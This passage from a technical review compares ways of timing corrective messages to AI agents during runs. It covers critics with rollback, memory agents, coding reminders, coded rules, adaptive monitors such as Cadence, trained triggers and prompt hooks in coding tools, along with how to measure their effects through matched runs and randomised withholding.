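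Blocking interventions in the first two steps recovered two to three points, but the same precaution can hurt performance on harder tasks. Qwen solved 6.9% to 7.9% of the household tasks when rollback was allowed at any time, but only 4.3% when it was allowed only late in the run, which was worse than no intervention. Requiring a minimum number of steps before intervening avoids disrupting an agent that is often right immediately, but it can also block the messages that a struggling agent needs most.

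A more detailed message had mixed effects. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation of the flagged action written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached without interventions, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Removing the warning's text raised Qwen's success rate by 2.3 points and lowered GLM's by the same amount.

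Even with perfect prediction, so that the critic rolled back actions only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by just 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Perfect prediction reduces d to zero but leaves r unchanged. Qwen failed 43% of the questions and rollback rescued about 18% of those, so rollback could add at most 0.43 × 0.18, or 7.7 points. Running each agent twice and keeping the better result would have added 6.7 to 11 points, but this requires a perfect way to choose between the two results.

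This ceiling applies to rollback, and it would be higher for a message that rescued more failures. Vasudev and colleagues deliberately tested simple interventions, and all their agents ran in a single framework. Many of the questions took only a step or two, whereas designers usually want triggers for long runs. The critic also predicted failure in general, so it identified no specific problem to report to the agent.

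### A memory agent that may stay silent

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from messages with specific content. Its Proactive Memory Agent is a second model that reads the last eight messages at every step and keeps notes on requirements, facts about the environment and failed attempts. It then either writes a short reminder, which the working agent sees only on its next call, or stays silent. In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status but the booking system listed a regular member. The agent working alone paid compensation because of the claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified record.

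Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent in the main tests, which covered command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and customer service (τ²-Bench).

| Benchmark | Working agent | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 85 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, 85 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
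| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gains on Terminal-Bench were seven extra tasks for Sonnet and two for Opus, and a gain of two could easily be luck. The larger gains came when a stronger model advised a weaker one, so they may partly reflect Opus's better judgement rather than the reminders themselves.

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, testing on τ²-Bench with Sonnet as the working agent.

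| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% |
| Reminder or silence | 61.2% |
| Reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| All notes shown at every step, no reminder | 58.6% |
| Reminders written without stored notes | 60.8% |

Choosing when to speak scored slightly higher than constant reminders when the three customer-service domains were weighted equally (64.3% against 63.5%), but constant reminders were ahead by about one task out of 278 when every task was weighted equally. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that choosing when to speak is better therefore depends on the weighting. The near tie seems to conflict with the OpenDev report, whose designers found that a reminder at every step became noise. However, the reminders in Wu and colleagues' study were newly written for each step, so they did not simply repeat.

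With reminders from an untrained 27-billion-parameter memory agent, a larger Qwen agent solved 54 tasks in a validation set, compared with 56 on its own. After the researchers trained the memory agent, the Qwen agent solved 58. The small model in a scored trigger has less to do, because the designer has already written the message and the model only has to recognise the situation.

### Reminders for coding agents

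The reminders in *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) are closer to those of a scored trigger. OPRD, or on-policy reminder distillation, is a method for training coding agents, but the researchers also tested its reminders during live runs. The system has a list of 32 situations, and ordinary code detects ten of them from the latest tool result. For instance, if an edit fails because the text to be replaced occurs in several places, the agent gets a fixed instruction to retry with more of the surrounding code.

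A judge model checks for the other 22 situations and writes a one-sentence reminder for any it finds. It also gives a confidence score, which must be at least 0.90 for the reminder to be used. Further rules limit how many reminders a run can receive, remove repeats, and hold back advice about checking an edit until the agent has made one. If no reminder passes, the system adds nothing. Each reminder applies only to the agent's next decision.

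With these reminders, the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved rose from 36.6% to 39.2%, averaged over three coding benchmarks. The gain may have been small partly because the agent often didn't follow the reminders. In a separate test, it corrected or avoided the flagged error in 45.8% of cases. This rose to 49.3% after general training on coding, and to 77.1% after further training on 2,000 examples of following reminders.

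The trained agent also gained more from reminders, at 4.9 points, but that experiment added a summary of the tests that failed in an earlier attempt, which a trigger monitoring a first attempt wouldn't have. Luo and colleagues ultimately want to make reminders unnecessary. Their fully trained 4-billion-parameter agent solved 47.9% of tasks without reminders, so a designer who can train the agent may get more from training it on reminders than from sending them.

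### Content, timing or agent

Vasudev, Wu and Luo used different agents, tasks, messages and monitors, so we can't tell from their results which difference matters most. Other experiments vary one factor at a time.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of tools that fail without an error message, tested timing by giving agents the same general warning either when a trigger fired or at a matched placebo moment. Of 57 workflows, a model labelled Flash completed 12 without warnings, 16 with warnings when the trigger fired and 17 with the placebo timing. For a model labelled Pro, the numbers were 14, 17 and 15. Attaching the warning to every tool result worked much better, raising completion by 14 points for Flash and 21 for Pro. The text around the warning could name alternative tools that the agents had no other way of discovering. Many of Pro's extra successes began with one of these tools,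 so the information may have been what helped.

Prompting at random times did nearly as well as using the critic in Vasudev's experiment, and constant reminders did as well as selective ones in Wu's, so choosing the moment carefully added little. This probably doesn't hold for messages that contain a claim. Advice to check the requirements is rarely wrong, but the detector puzzle's notice that the rule appears to have changed is misleading if it arrives before the change.

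A message can also have an effect that depends little on its content. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted reminders into long coding sessions to restore the assistant's intended persona, and a judge rated the result from 0 to 3. The average was 1.54 without an insertion and 2.99 with the real reminder. An insertion of the same form about converting units produced about a third of that improvement, with an average of 2.00. The judge rated style, not task completion, but the result shows why a test of wording should include an unrelated message as well as no message.

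The agent's success rate matters too, even if r and d stay the same. If a trigger has a recovery rate of 20% and a disruption rate of 5%, the break-even failure rate is 20%. An agent that fails half of its tasks gains 7.5 percentage points from this trigger, while one that fails a tenth loses 2.5. A trigger that helped an earlier agent can therefore harm a better successor. In the detector puzzle with the later rule change, the plain agent solved all 50 puzzles, which left no failures to recover, and the full system solved fewer.

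### Problems that agents fix by themselves

Even when a trigger correctly detects an error, its message can be unnecessary because the agent may recover without it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors made by agents operating computers or websites without outside help. The agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in computer tasks, usually within two steps, and from 32.8% of those in web tasks, usually within three. A trigger that detected every error in the computer tasks would have sent more than half of its messages to agents that were about to correct themselves.

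Fixing one problem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, but in only 18.0% of runs where they recovered from some but not all, which is no better than the 20.6% for runs with no recovery. Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so these rates are a baseline that an injected message has to improve on.

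Meta's Wink, a system that sends corrective guidance to coding agents, shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the 15 steps after each intervention and decide whether the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress. It judged that 90.9% of runs with a single intervention had recovered. There was no control group, so this figure includes agents that would have recovered anyway. It also covers only a short part of the run and not the outcome of the task, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out.

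Comparisons with a control group showed benefits, but much smaller ones than the 90% recovery rate might suggest. In one experiment, Wink monitored two groups of runs but sent guidance to only one. Its checks found misbehaviour 15.1% of the time in the group with guidance and 18.6% in the other. In a separate 15-day test on live traffic, guidance lowered the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07% and reduced the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%.

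### Matched runs

The most direct test is to run the same tasks with and without the trigger and count recoveries and disruptions. But two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, even at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026) repeated a set of 980 coding tasks under identical conditions and found that 11.5% changed between pass and fail. At that rate, 100 tasks would show about six recoveries and six disruptions without any intervention. Qwen's HotPotQA runs had seven recoveries and eleven disruptions.

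Chance inflates r and d, but on average it cancels out of the change in success. If a message has no effect, the expected break-even point equals the agent's actual failure rate. A designer can measure the noise by running the tasks twice without the trigger and counting how many results change. The same caution applies to any study that sorts tasks by a single unassisted run, because some tasks in each group would move to the other on a rerun. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorts its tasks this way, into 145 solved and 155 unsolved.

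Small gains take many runs to detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks and found that the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36.

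Copying a run at the moment the trigger fires removes some of this noise. *SWE-Shift* (2026) uses this method to study how agents cope when a task changes midway. It saves the agent's history and files at a checkpoint, then restores them twice and makes the change in only one copy. To test a trigger, the designer would send the message to only one copy. Because both copies share everything before the trigger fires, only later chance events can blur the comparison, and continuing each copy several times can average those out. The method works only if the designer can restore the agent's surroundings, which rules out conversations with real customers.

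### Withholding the message at random

Random withholding can measure the message's effect on live runs. Each time the score reaches the threshold, the system chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to send the message or only record the firing. Because the choice is random, any difference in success between the two groups beyond random variation is an effect of the message.

The method comes from research on health apps, where *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposed randomising each prompt instead of each person. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes the BariFit trial. Each morning for 112 days, participants had a 50% chance of receiving a text reminder to log their food.

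Suppose a trigger fires in 400 runs and the system withholds the message in half of them. If 116 of the 200 runs with the message succeed and 100 of the 200 without it do, the estimated gain is eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +18. Reliably detecting a five-point gain over a 50% success rate would take about 1,560 firings in each group. If the trigger is instead switched on or off for whole runs and fires in only one run in five, a five-point gain among those runs becomes a one-point gain overall, and the test needs about five times as many runs in total as withholding the message when the trigger fires.

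The designer must also decide what happens after a message is withheld. If the trigger is limited to one firing per run, a withheld message should count as that firing. Otherwise the message may arrive a few steps later, and the test would compare an early message with a late one. If the trigger can fire repeatedly, the system can toss the coin each time, but the test then measures the effect of one message in a run where about half of the later ones also arrive.

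Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied this design to agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Before each tool call, the system decided at random whether GPT-6 Luna would review it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or, in customer-service tasks, ask the customer for more information, so it had more control over the run than an injected message would. The researchers distinguish the effect of one review when later reviews remain random, the effect of one review when no others follow, and the gain from using a fixed policy throughout a run. Random assignment is enough to estimate the first, but estimating the other two requires extra assumptions about how the effect varies.

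The benefit depended on what the agent was doing. For Claude Haiku 5.5 in a retail test, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing calls for account details helped. For GPT-5 nano on simulated phone tasks, reviewing all calls about time and calculations added 1.8 points to a score that allows partial credit, though the interval included zero. Reviewing only those that built a timestamp added 6.9 points. The phone experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few such findings could be due to chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming them in new trials.

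They leave situations that a language model has to recognise, such as an agent contradicting itself, to future work. For a scored trigger, the designer could decide at random whether to send the message, separately for each condition, because one message may help while another does harm. Another group of runs could receive the same message at a random step. Comparing that group with the runs where the judge chose the step would show whether the judge is worth using.

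## Other ways to decide when to inject

A scored judge is worth using only if simpler methods can't find the right moments to prompt the agent equally well. Ordinary code can search the log for patterns or send messages at fixed intervals. A small trained model can replace the prompted judge, or a language model can answer yes or no instead of giving a number.

### Coded rules

The coding agent OpenDev uses only code to decide when to send a reminder. Before each of the agent's steps, eight detectors look for the following:

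- a failed tool call that the agent has not retried
- five or more file reads in a row
- a second attempt at an action that the system refused
- a claim to be finished while the to-do list has open items
- further work after the list is complete
- an approved plan that the agent has not started
- results from a helper agent that the main agent has not used
- an empty final message

Software can read all of these from its own records, so a check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same log. But a developer has to anticipate each situation and write a detector and a message for it.

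OpenDev also limits repetition. It reminds the agent about open items at most twice and about a failed call at most three times, and it announces an approved plan only once. If the agent still doesn't respond, OpenDev lets it continue.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* credits part of the benefit to how OpenDev phrases and labels its messages. An early version told the agent to try again after any error. A later version distinguishes six kinds of error and gives specific advice, such as rereading a file that has changed since the agent last read it. OpenDev also labels each message with a role, such as "system" for standing instructions or "user" for what a person types. Agents reportedly followed reminders noticeably more often when the reminders had the user role, perhaps because a new user message seems to call for a response.

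These design reports don't include results from controlled experiments. The report gives no compliance rate for either role and no recovery rate for either kind of error message. It describes the error advice as a system message in one place and reminders in general as user messages in another. A designer can test the effect of the role by choosing system or user at random each time a reminder fires.

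There is more systematic evidence for LivePlan, a monitor that uses coded rules to detect loops and stalled or skipped phases of work. When a rule fires, a language model writes advice for the agent. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), agents with LivePlan solved more tasks on two benchmarks than agents without it, and LivePlan intervened less often than an adviser on a fixed schedule. LivePlan also did better than SAGE, whose guidance was as specific as line numbers. These details were often wrong, but the agents followed them anyway.

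Wang and colleagues looked at what such rules miss before building their own monitor, Cadence. They ran LivePlan on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, and the agent failed 152 of them. No rule fired in 35 of the failed runs. Two experts read those 35 runs and found reasoning errors: the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix, or fixed only part of the problem. Such errors don't always produce a loop or another pattern that code can count.

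But LivePlan did fire in the other 117 failed runs, and its advice did not prevent those failures. Even if a better detector had fired in the 35 failed runs where LivePlan did not, and all 35 had then succeeded, the success rate would have risen by less than 12 percentage points.

### Schedules and adaptive checking

Prompting the agent on a schedule requires no detector. To see how often a monitor should check, Wang and colleagues ran the same 300 tasks with GPT-5-mini as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor. At each check, GPT-5.2 read the agent's recent steps and wrote guidance. Without a monitor, the agent had solved 145 of the 300 tasks.

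More frequent checks helped on the 155 tasks that the agent had previously failed. It solved 37 of them with a check every three steps, but only 22 with a check every 15. Some would probably have passed on a rerun anyway, so the difference between intervals is better evidence of the checks' effect than either figure alone. On the tasks it had previously solved, the agent succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and longer intervals mainly saved tokens.

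Cadence therefore adjusts the interval during the run. At each check, GPT-5.2 reads the task, the steps since the last check, its own recent guidance and the action that the agent proposes to take next. It then chooses one of two levels of guidance:

- **Advisory:** the agent's action goes ahead, and Cadence adds advice for later steps.
- **Replacement:** Cadence discards the action, adds corrective guidance and has the agent choose again.

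Cadence makes its first check at step 5. After advisory guidance, the interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. After a replacement, it returns to five steps. For example, if the first two checks produce only advice, the checks fall at steps 5, 12 and 21. If Cadence replaces the action at step 21, the next check is at step 26.

The main experiment used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent in two agent frameworks, mini-swe-agent and Moatless. GPT-5.2 was again the monitor.

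| When the monitor intervenes | Who writes the message | Solved, mini-swe-agent | Solved, Moatless | Monitor calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 17.0% | 24.0% | – |
| When a rule fires | Researchers, in advance | 24.0% | 25.7% | – |
| When a rule fires (LivePlan) | GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 35.3% | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| Every five steps | GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 30.7% | 10.1 and 4.6 |
| Adaptive interval (Cadence) | GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 39.7% | 5.9 and 4.0 |

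Cadence solved 76 more tasks than the unmonitored agent in mini-swe-agent and 47 more in Moatless. Its lead over LivePlan in Moatless could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

The rules with prewritten messages are the closest to a scored trigger. With them, mini-swe-agent solved 21 more tasks and Moatless solved 5 more, though a gain of 5 could easily be luck. When GPT-5.2 wrote the messages and the rules stayed the same, the gains were 29 and 34. In Moatless, at least, the content of the message mattered more than having a rule to time it.

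In one of Cadence's successes, the monitor told the agent which code to change, which a message written in advance couldn't have done. The agent was fixing how Django, a web framework, deletes records. It had changed the standard deletion code, but the records in question went through a separate fast path. The monitor blocked the submission and told the agent to change the fast path instead. A designer could have prepared only more general advice, such as "check that your edit addresses the cause".

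Cadence also gives guidance at every check, even when the run is going well. It decides how strongly and how often to intervene, but not whether to. Its results therefore can't show how well a monitor would recognise when a message is needed.

Further tests suggest that the two levels of guidance raised the success rate, while the adaptive interval mostly saved calls. In mini-swe-agent, a monitor with two levels and a fixed interval of five steps solved 42.0% of tasks, almost the same as Cadence, but used 8.0 calls per task instead of 5.9. With an interval of three, it solved 45.7% using 12.5 calls per task, though the difference in success rate from Cadence could be due to chance. With an interval of seven, it used about as many calls as Cadence but solved only 33.3%.

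The cost comparison is less clear. Total tokens per task fell from 1.42 million to 1.03 million in mini-swe-agent, partly because runs were shorter, but rose from 0.32 million to 0.48 million in Moatless. These totals weight GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tokens equally, although the two models may have different prices.

Part of the gain probably came from having a stronger model advise a weaker one. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, Cadence added only 14 solved tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to intervene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both gave smaller gains than GPT-5.2 as monitors. Wang and colleagues did not try a small model as the monitor.

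Problems with advice were more common than problems with timing in the runs that still failed. Wang and colleagues examined 284 of these runs, excluding those that ran out of steps. They attributed 50% to a wrong diagnosis or poor guidance from the monitor, and 39% to the agent not fully following good guidance. In 8%, the run ended before the first check.

A scored trigger could also use the interval rule, checking again soon after a high score and waiting longer after a low one. Fewer checks would use less compute and leave fewer chances for a false alarm. But if the condition arose just after a check, the message could arrive up to 20 steps late.

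### Trained triggers

A designer with enough labelled examples can train a small model to make the decision. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* for assistants that watch a person work at a computer and occasionally offer help. This task differs from monitoring an agent, but the decision is similar. After each event, such as opening a file or searching the web, the system either offers a suggestion or stays silent.

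Their trigger represents the session as a graph. Each event is a point, linked to the events before it and to the files, applications and web pages it involved. If someone edits the same script three times, all three events link to that script, so the model doesn't have to infer from the text that they are related. The model passes information along these links three times, then outputs a probability that help is needed, and the trigger fires at 0.5. The trained part has 1.16 million parameters and relies on a ready-made text encoder with another 109 million.

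The table compares some of the nine triggers the researchers tested. AUROC here measures how well each trigger ranked events that required a suggestion above events that didn't.

| Trigger | AUROC | Delay on a server | Delay on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table based on the event's verb | 0.585 | under 0.001 ms | under 0.001 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, yes/no | 0.668 | 40 ms | 162 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no | 0.644 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms |
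| Qwen3-0.6B, writes a suggestion or leaves it empty | 0.505 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 11 ms | 14 ms |

The graph model beat the best language model by 7 points and was almost four times as fast on the server. The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers trained the language models on data from the same source. However, the largest language model had 8 billion parameters, and none gave a score from 0 to 10. A larger prompted judge might have ranked the events better. An AUROC of 0.738 also means many errors at any threshold.

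Good timing again helped less than good content. Liu and colleagues scored the suggestions by F1, averaged over the 14 language models that wrote them. Asking for a suggestion after every event, instead of only when the trigger fired, lowered F1 by 3.2 points. Using random files and applications instead of the ones the graph model picked lowered it by 8.6 points.

The graph model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.336. The researchers lowered the error to 0.227 by dividing each logit by 3.27, which turns a probability of 90% into 66%. This correction moves every probability towards 50% but never across it, so it can't fix a model that predicts too often that help is needed. That may be the remaining problem, because 88% of the original training labels indicated that help was needed, compared with about 34% of the test labels used to measure calibration.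 Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to each logit, could shift all the probabilities down.

The choice of threshold made little difference. The average F1 over five language models was 72.1 at a threshold of 0.5, and it stayed between 70.4 and 73.1 for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. Choosing the best threshold for each run after seeing the test results added at most 1.5 points. When the researchers chose a threshold using four of the models and applied it to the fifth, F1 was an average of 0.4 points lower than with a threshold tuned for the fifth.

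This is weaker evidence than it may seem that a threshold carries over from one agent to another. The language model that wrote the suggestion changed, but the trigger's input was still the same record of a person's activity. With a scored trigger, changing the agent also changes the judge's input, because the new agent writes different messages and makes different mistakes.

The main drawback of a trained trigger is the preparation it requires. Liu and colleagues needed events labelled by whether help was appropriate, plus hand-written rules for extracting files, applications and searches from the text. Their method might transfer to an agent's log, which also contains recurring files and commands, but they did not test this. Adding a new condition would mean collecting labels and training again, while a prompted judge needs only a new sentence in its prompt and some test cases.

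### Yes-or-no checks in coding tools

Coding tools already let users have a small model judge an agent as it runs. In Claude Code, a hook is a check that runs automatically at a set point, such as before a tool call or when the agent finishes responding. Most hooks run ordinary code, but Anthropic's *Hooks reference* also describes prompt hooks, for which the user writes a rule or condition in plain language and a model returns true or false with a reason. The model is Claude Haiku by default, and it has 30 seconds to answer.

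The effect of a false alarm depends on when it occurs. If the agent is about to stop, the judge's reason becomes its next instruction and it keeps working. Before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call and by default ends the turn, though a setting lets the agent read the reason and continue. A false alarm can therefore do more harm than an unneeded reminder. The judge also writes the message itself, whereas a scored trigger sends text the designer has approved.

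Claude Code's /goal command applies the same mechanism to a whole task. The user states a completion condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". After each of the agent's turns, a small model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet. The "impossible" verdict may be the least reliable, since even large judge models in OSWorld-Pro were poor at recognising impossible subgoals.

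The small model can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose a result that will appear in the conversation and to state how the agent should prove it. If a check requires looking at the code, an experimental kind of hook starts a second agent that can read it.

Anthropic describes the cost of these checks as typically negligible next to the agent's own. This is consistent with the 30% to 50% that triggers added in the detector puzzle, because /goal checks one condition at the end of a turn, which can contain dozens of tool calls, while the puzzle's judge could rate four conditions after every action. But /goal can't catch a problem in the middle of a turn.

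Cursor, another coding tool, has prompt hooks that return the same kind of answer. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, an action goes ahead by default if its hook crashes, times out or returns malformed output, but users can reverse this default for security checks. Both tools also limit how many times a hook can keep an agent from stopping. Cursor's default limit is five, and Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks without progress.

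These hooks are easy to word wrongly because true means the action may proceed. A designer who moves the condition "the agent is repeating itself" from a scored trigger to a hook should reverse it, for example to "the agent is trying something new". In *Question about Stop hook with type*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user told the model to return false, so the check could never pass. The advice was to describe a condition and let the model decide. Neither company's documentation gives accuracy figures for its prompt hooks.

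### A yes or a number

A yes/no answer leaves the threshold to the judge. If a needless message does little harm, a designer can lower a score threshold from 6 to 4, but can adjust a yes/no judge only by rewording the question or changing the model. A plain no also doesn't show whether the case was close to a yes, as in Modgil's test.

A designer can recover a score from a yes/no question if the provider returns token probabilities. Liu and colleagues did this for their two yes/no models, using the formula

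score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives yes a probability of 30% and no a probability of 60%, the score is 0.33. This method takes a single short call and avoids the problem of judges using only a few of the numbers from 0 to 10. But it has the same drawbacks as the expected score, such as leaving no room for written reasoning before answering.

A direct comparison would ask one judge for both a yes/no answer and a score on the same excerpts from agents' runs. The existing evidence is indirect. In JudgeSense, rewording the prompt lowered agreement more for ratings of coherence than for yes/no answers about facts, but most of that gap closed when the researchers split the ratings into high and low. Much of the apparent advantage of yes/no questions may therefore disappear when a threshold turns the score into a decision. The two tasks also differed in subject, so the remaining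 gap may not come from the type of answer.

### Matching the method to the condition

The best method depends mainly on what someone would have to read to know whether the condition holds.

| Method | Cost and delay of a check | Preparation | A condition or message it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | Almost none | A detector and a limit on repeats | "The same test has failed three times with no edit in between" |
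| Fixed schedule | None, if the message is ready | An interval | "Reread the requirements", which is rarely wrong |
| Trained model | Milliseconds for a small one | Labelled examples for each condition | A condition that recurs across thousands of similar runs |
| Yes/no judge | One call to a small model | A sentence and some test cases | "All the tests pass", when the results are in the conversation |
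| Scored judge | One call or more | A sentence, and labelled runs to set the threshold | "The latest edit does not address the cause the agent identified" |

A scored judge is most useful when the condition depends on the meaning of the text, one kind of error does more harm than the other, and the designer doesn't have enough examples to train a model. If the designer doesn't label any runs, they have no good basis for choosing the threshold, so a score has little advantage over a yes or no.

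Designers can also combine the methods, for instance by having code call the judge only after a test fails. This setup misses any problem that the code filters out, such as a wrong fix that passes the tests.

A designer who collects labelled runs to set a judge's threshold can later use them to train a smaller model. This is worth the effort only if the trigger runs often enough for the savings to matter and its message has already been shown to help, since a smaller model can make the trigger faster but doesn't improve the message.
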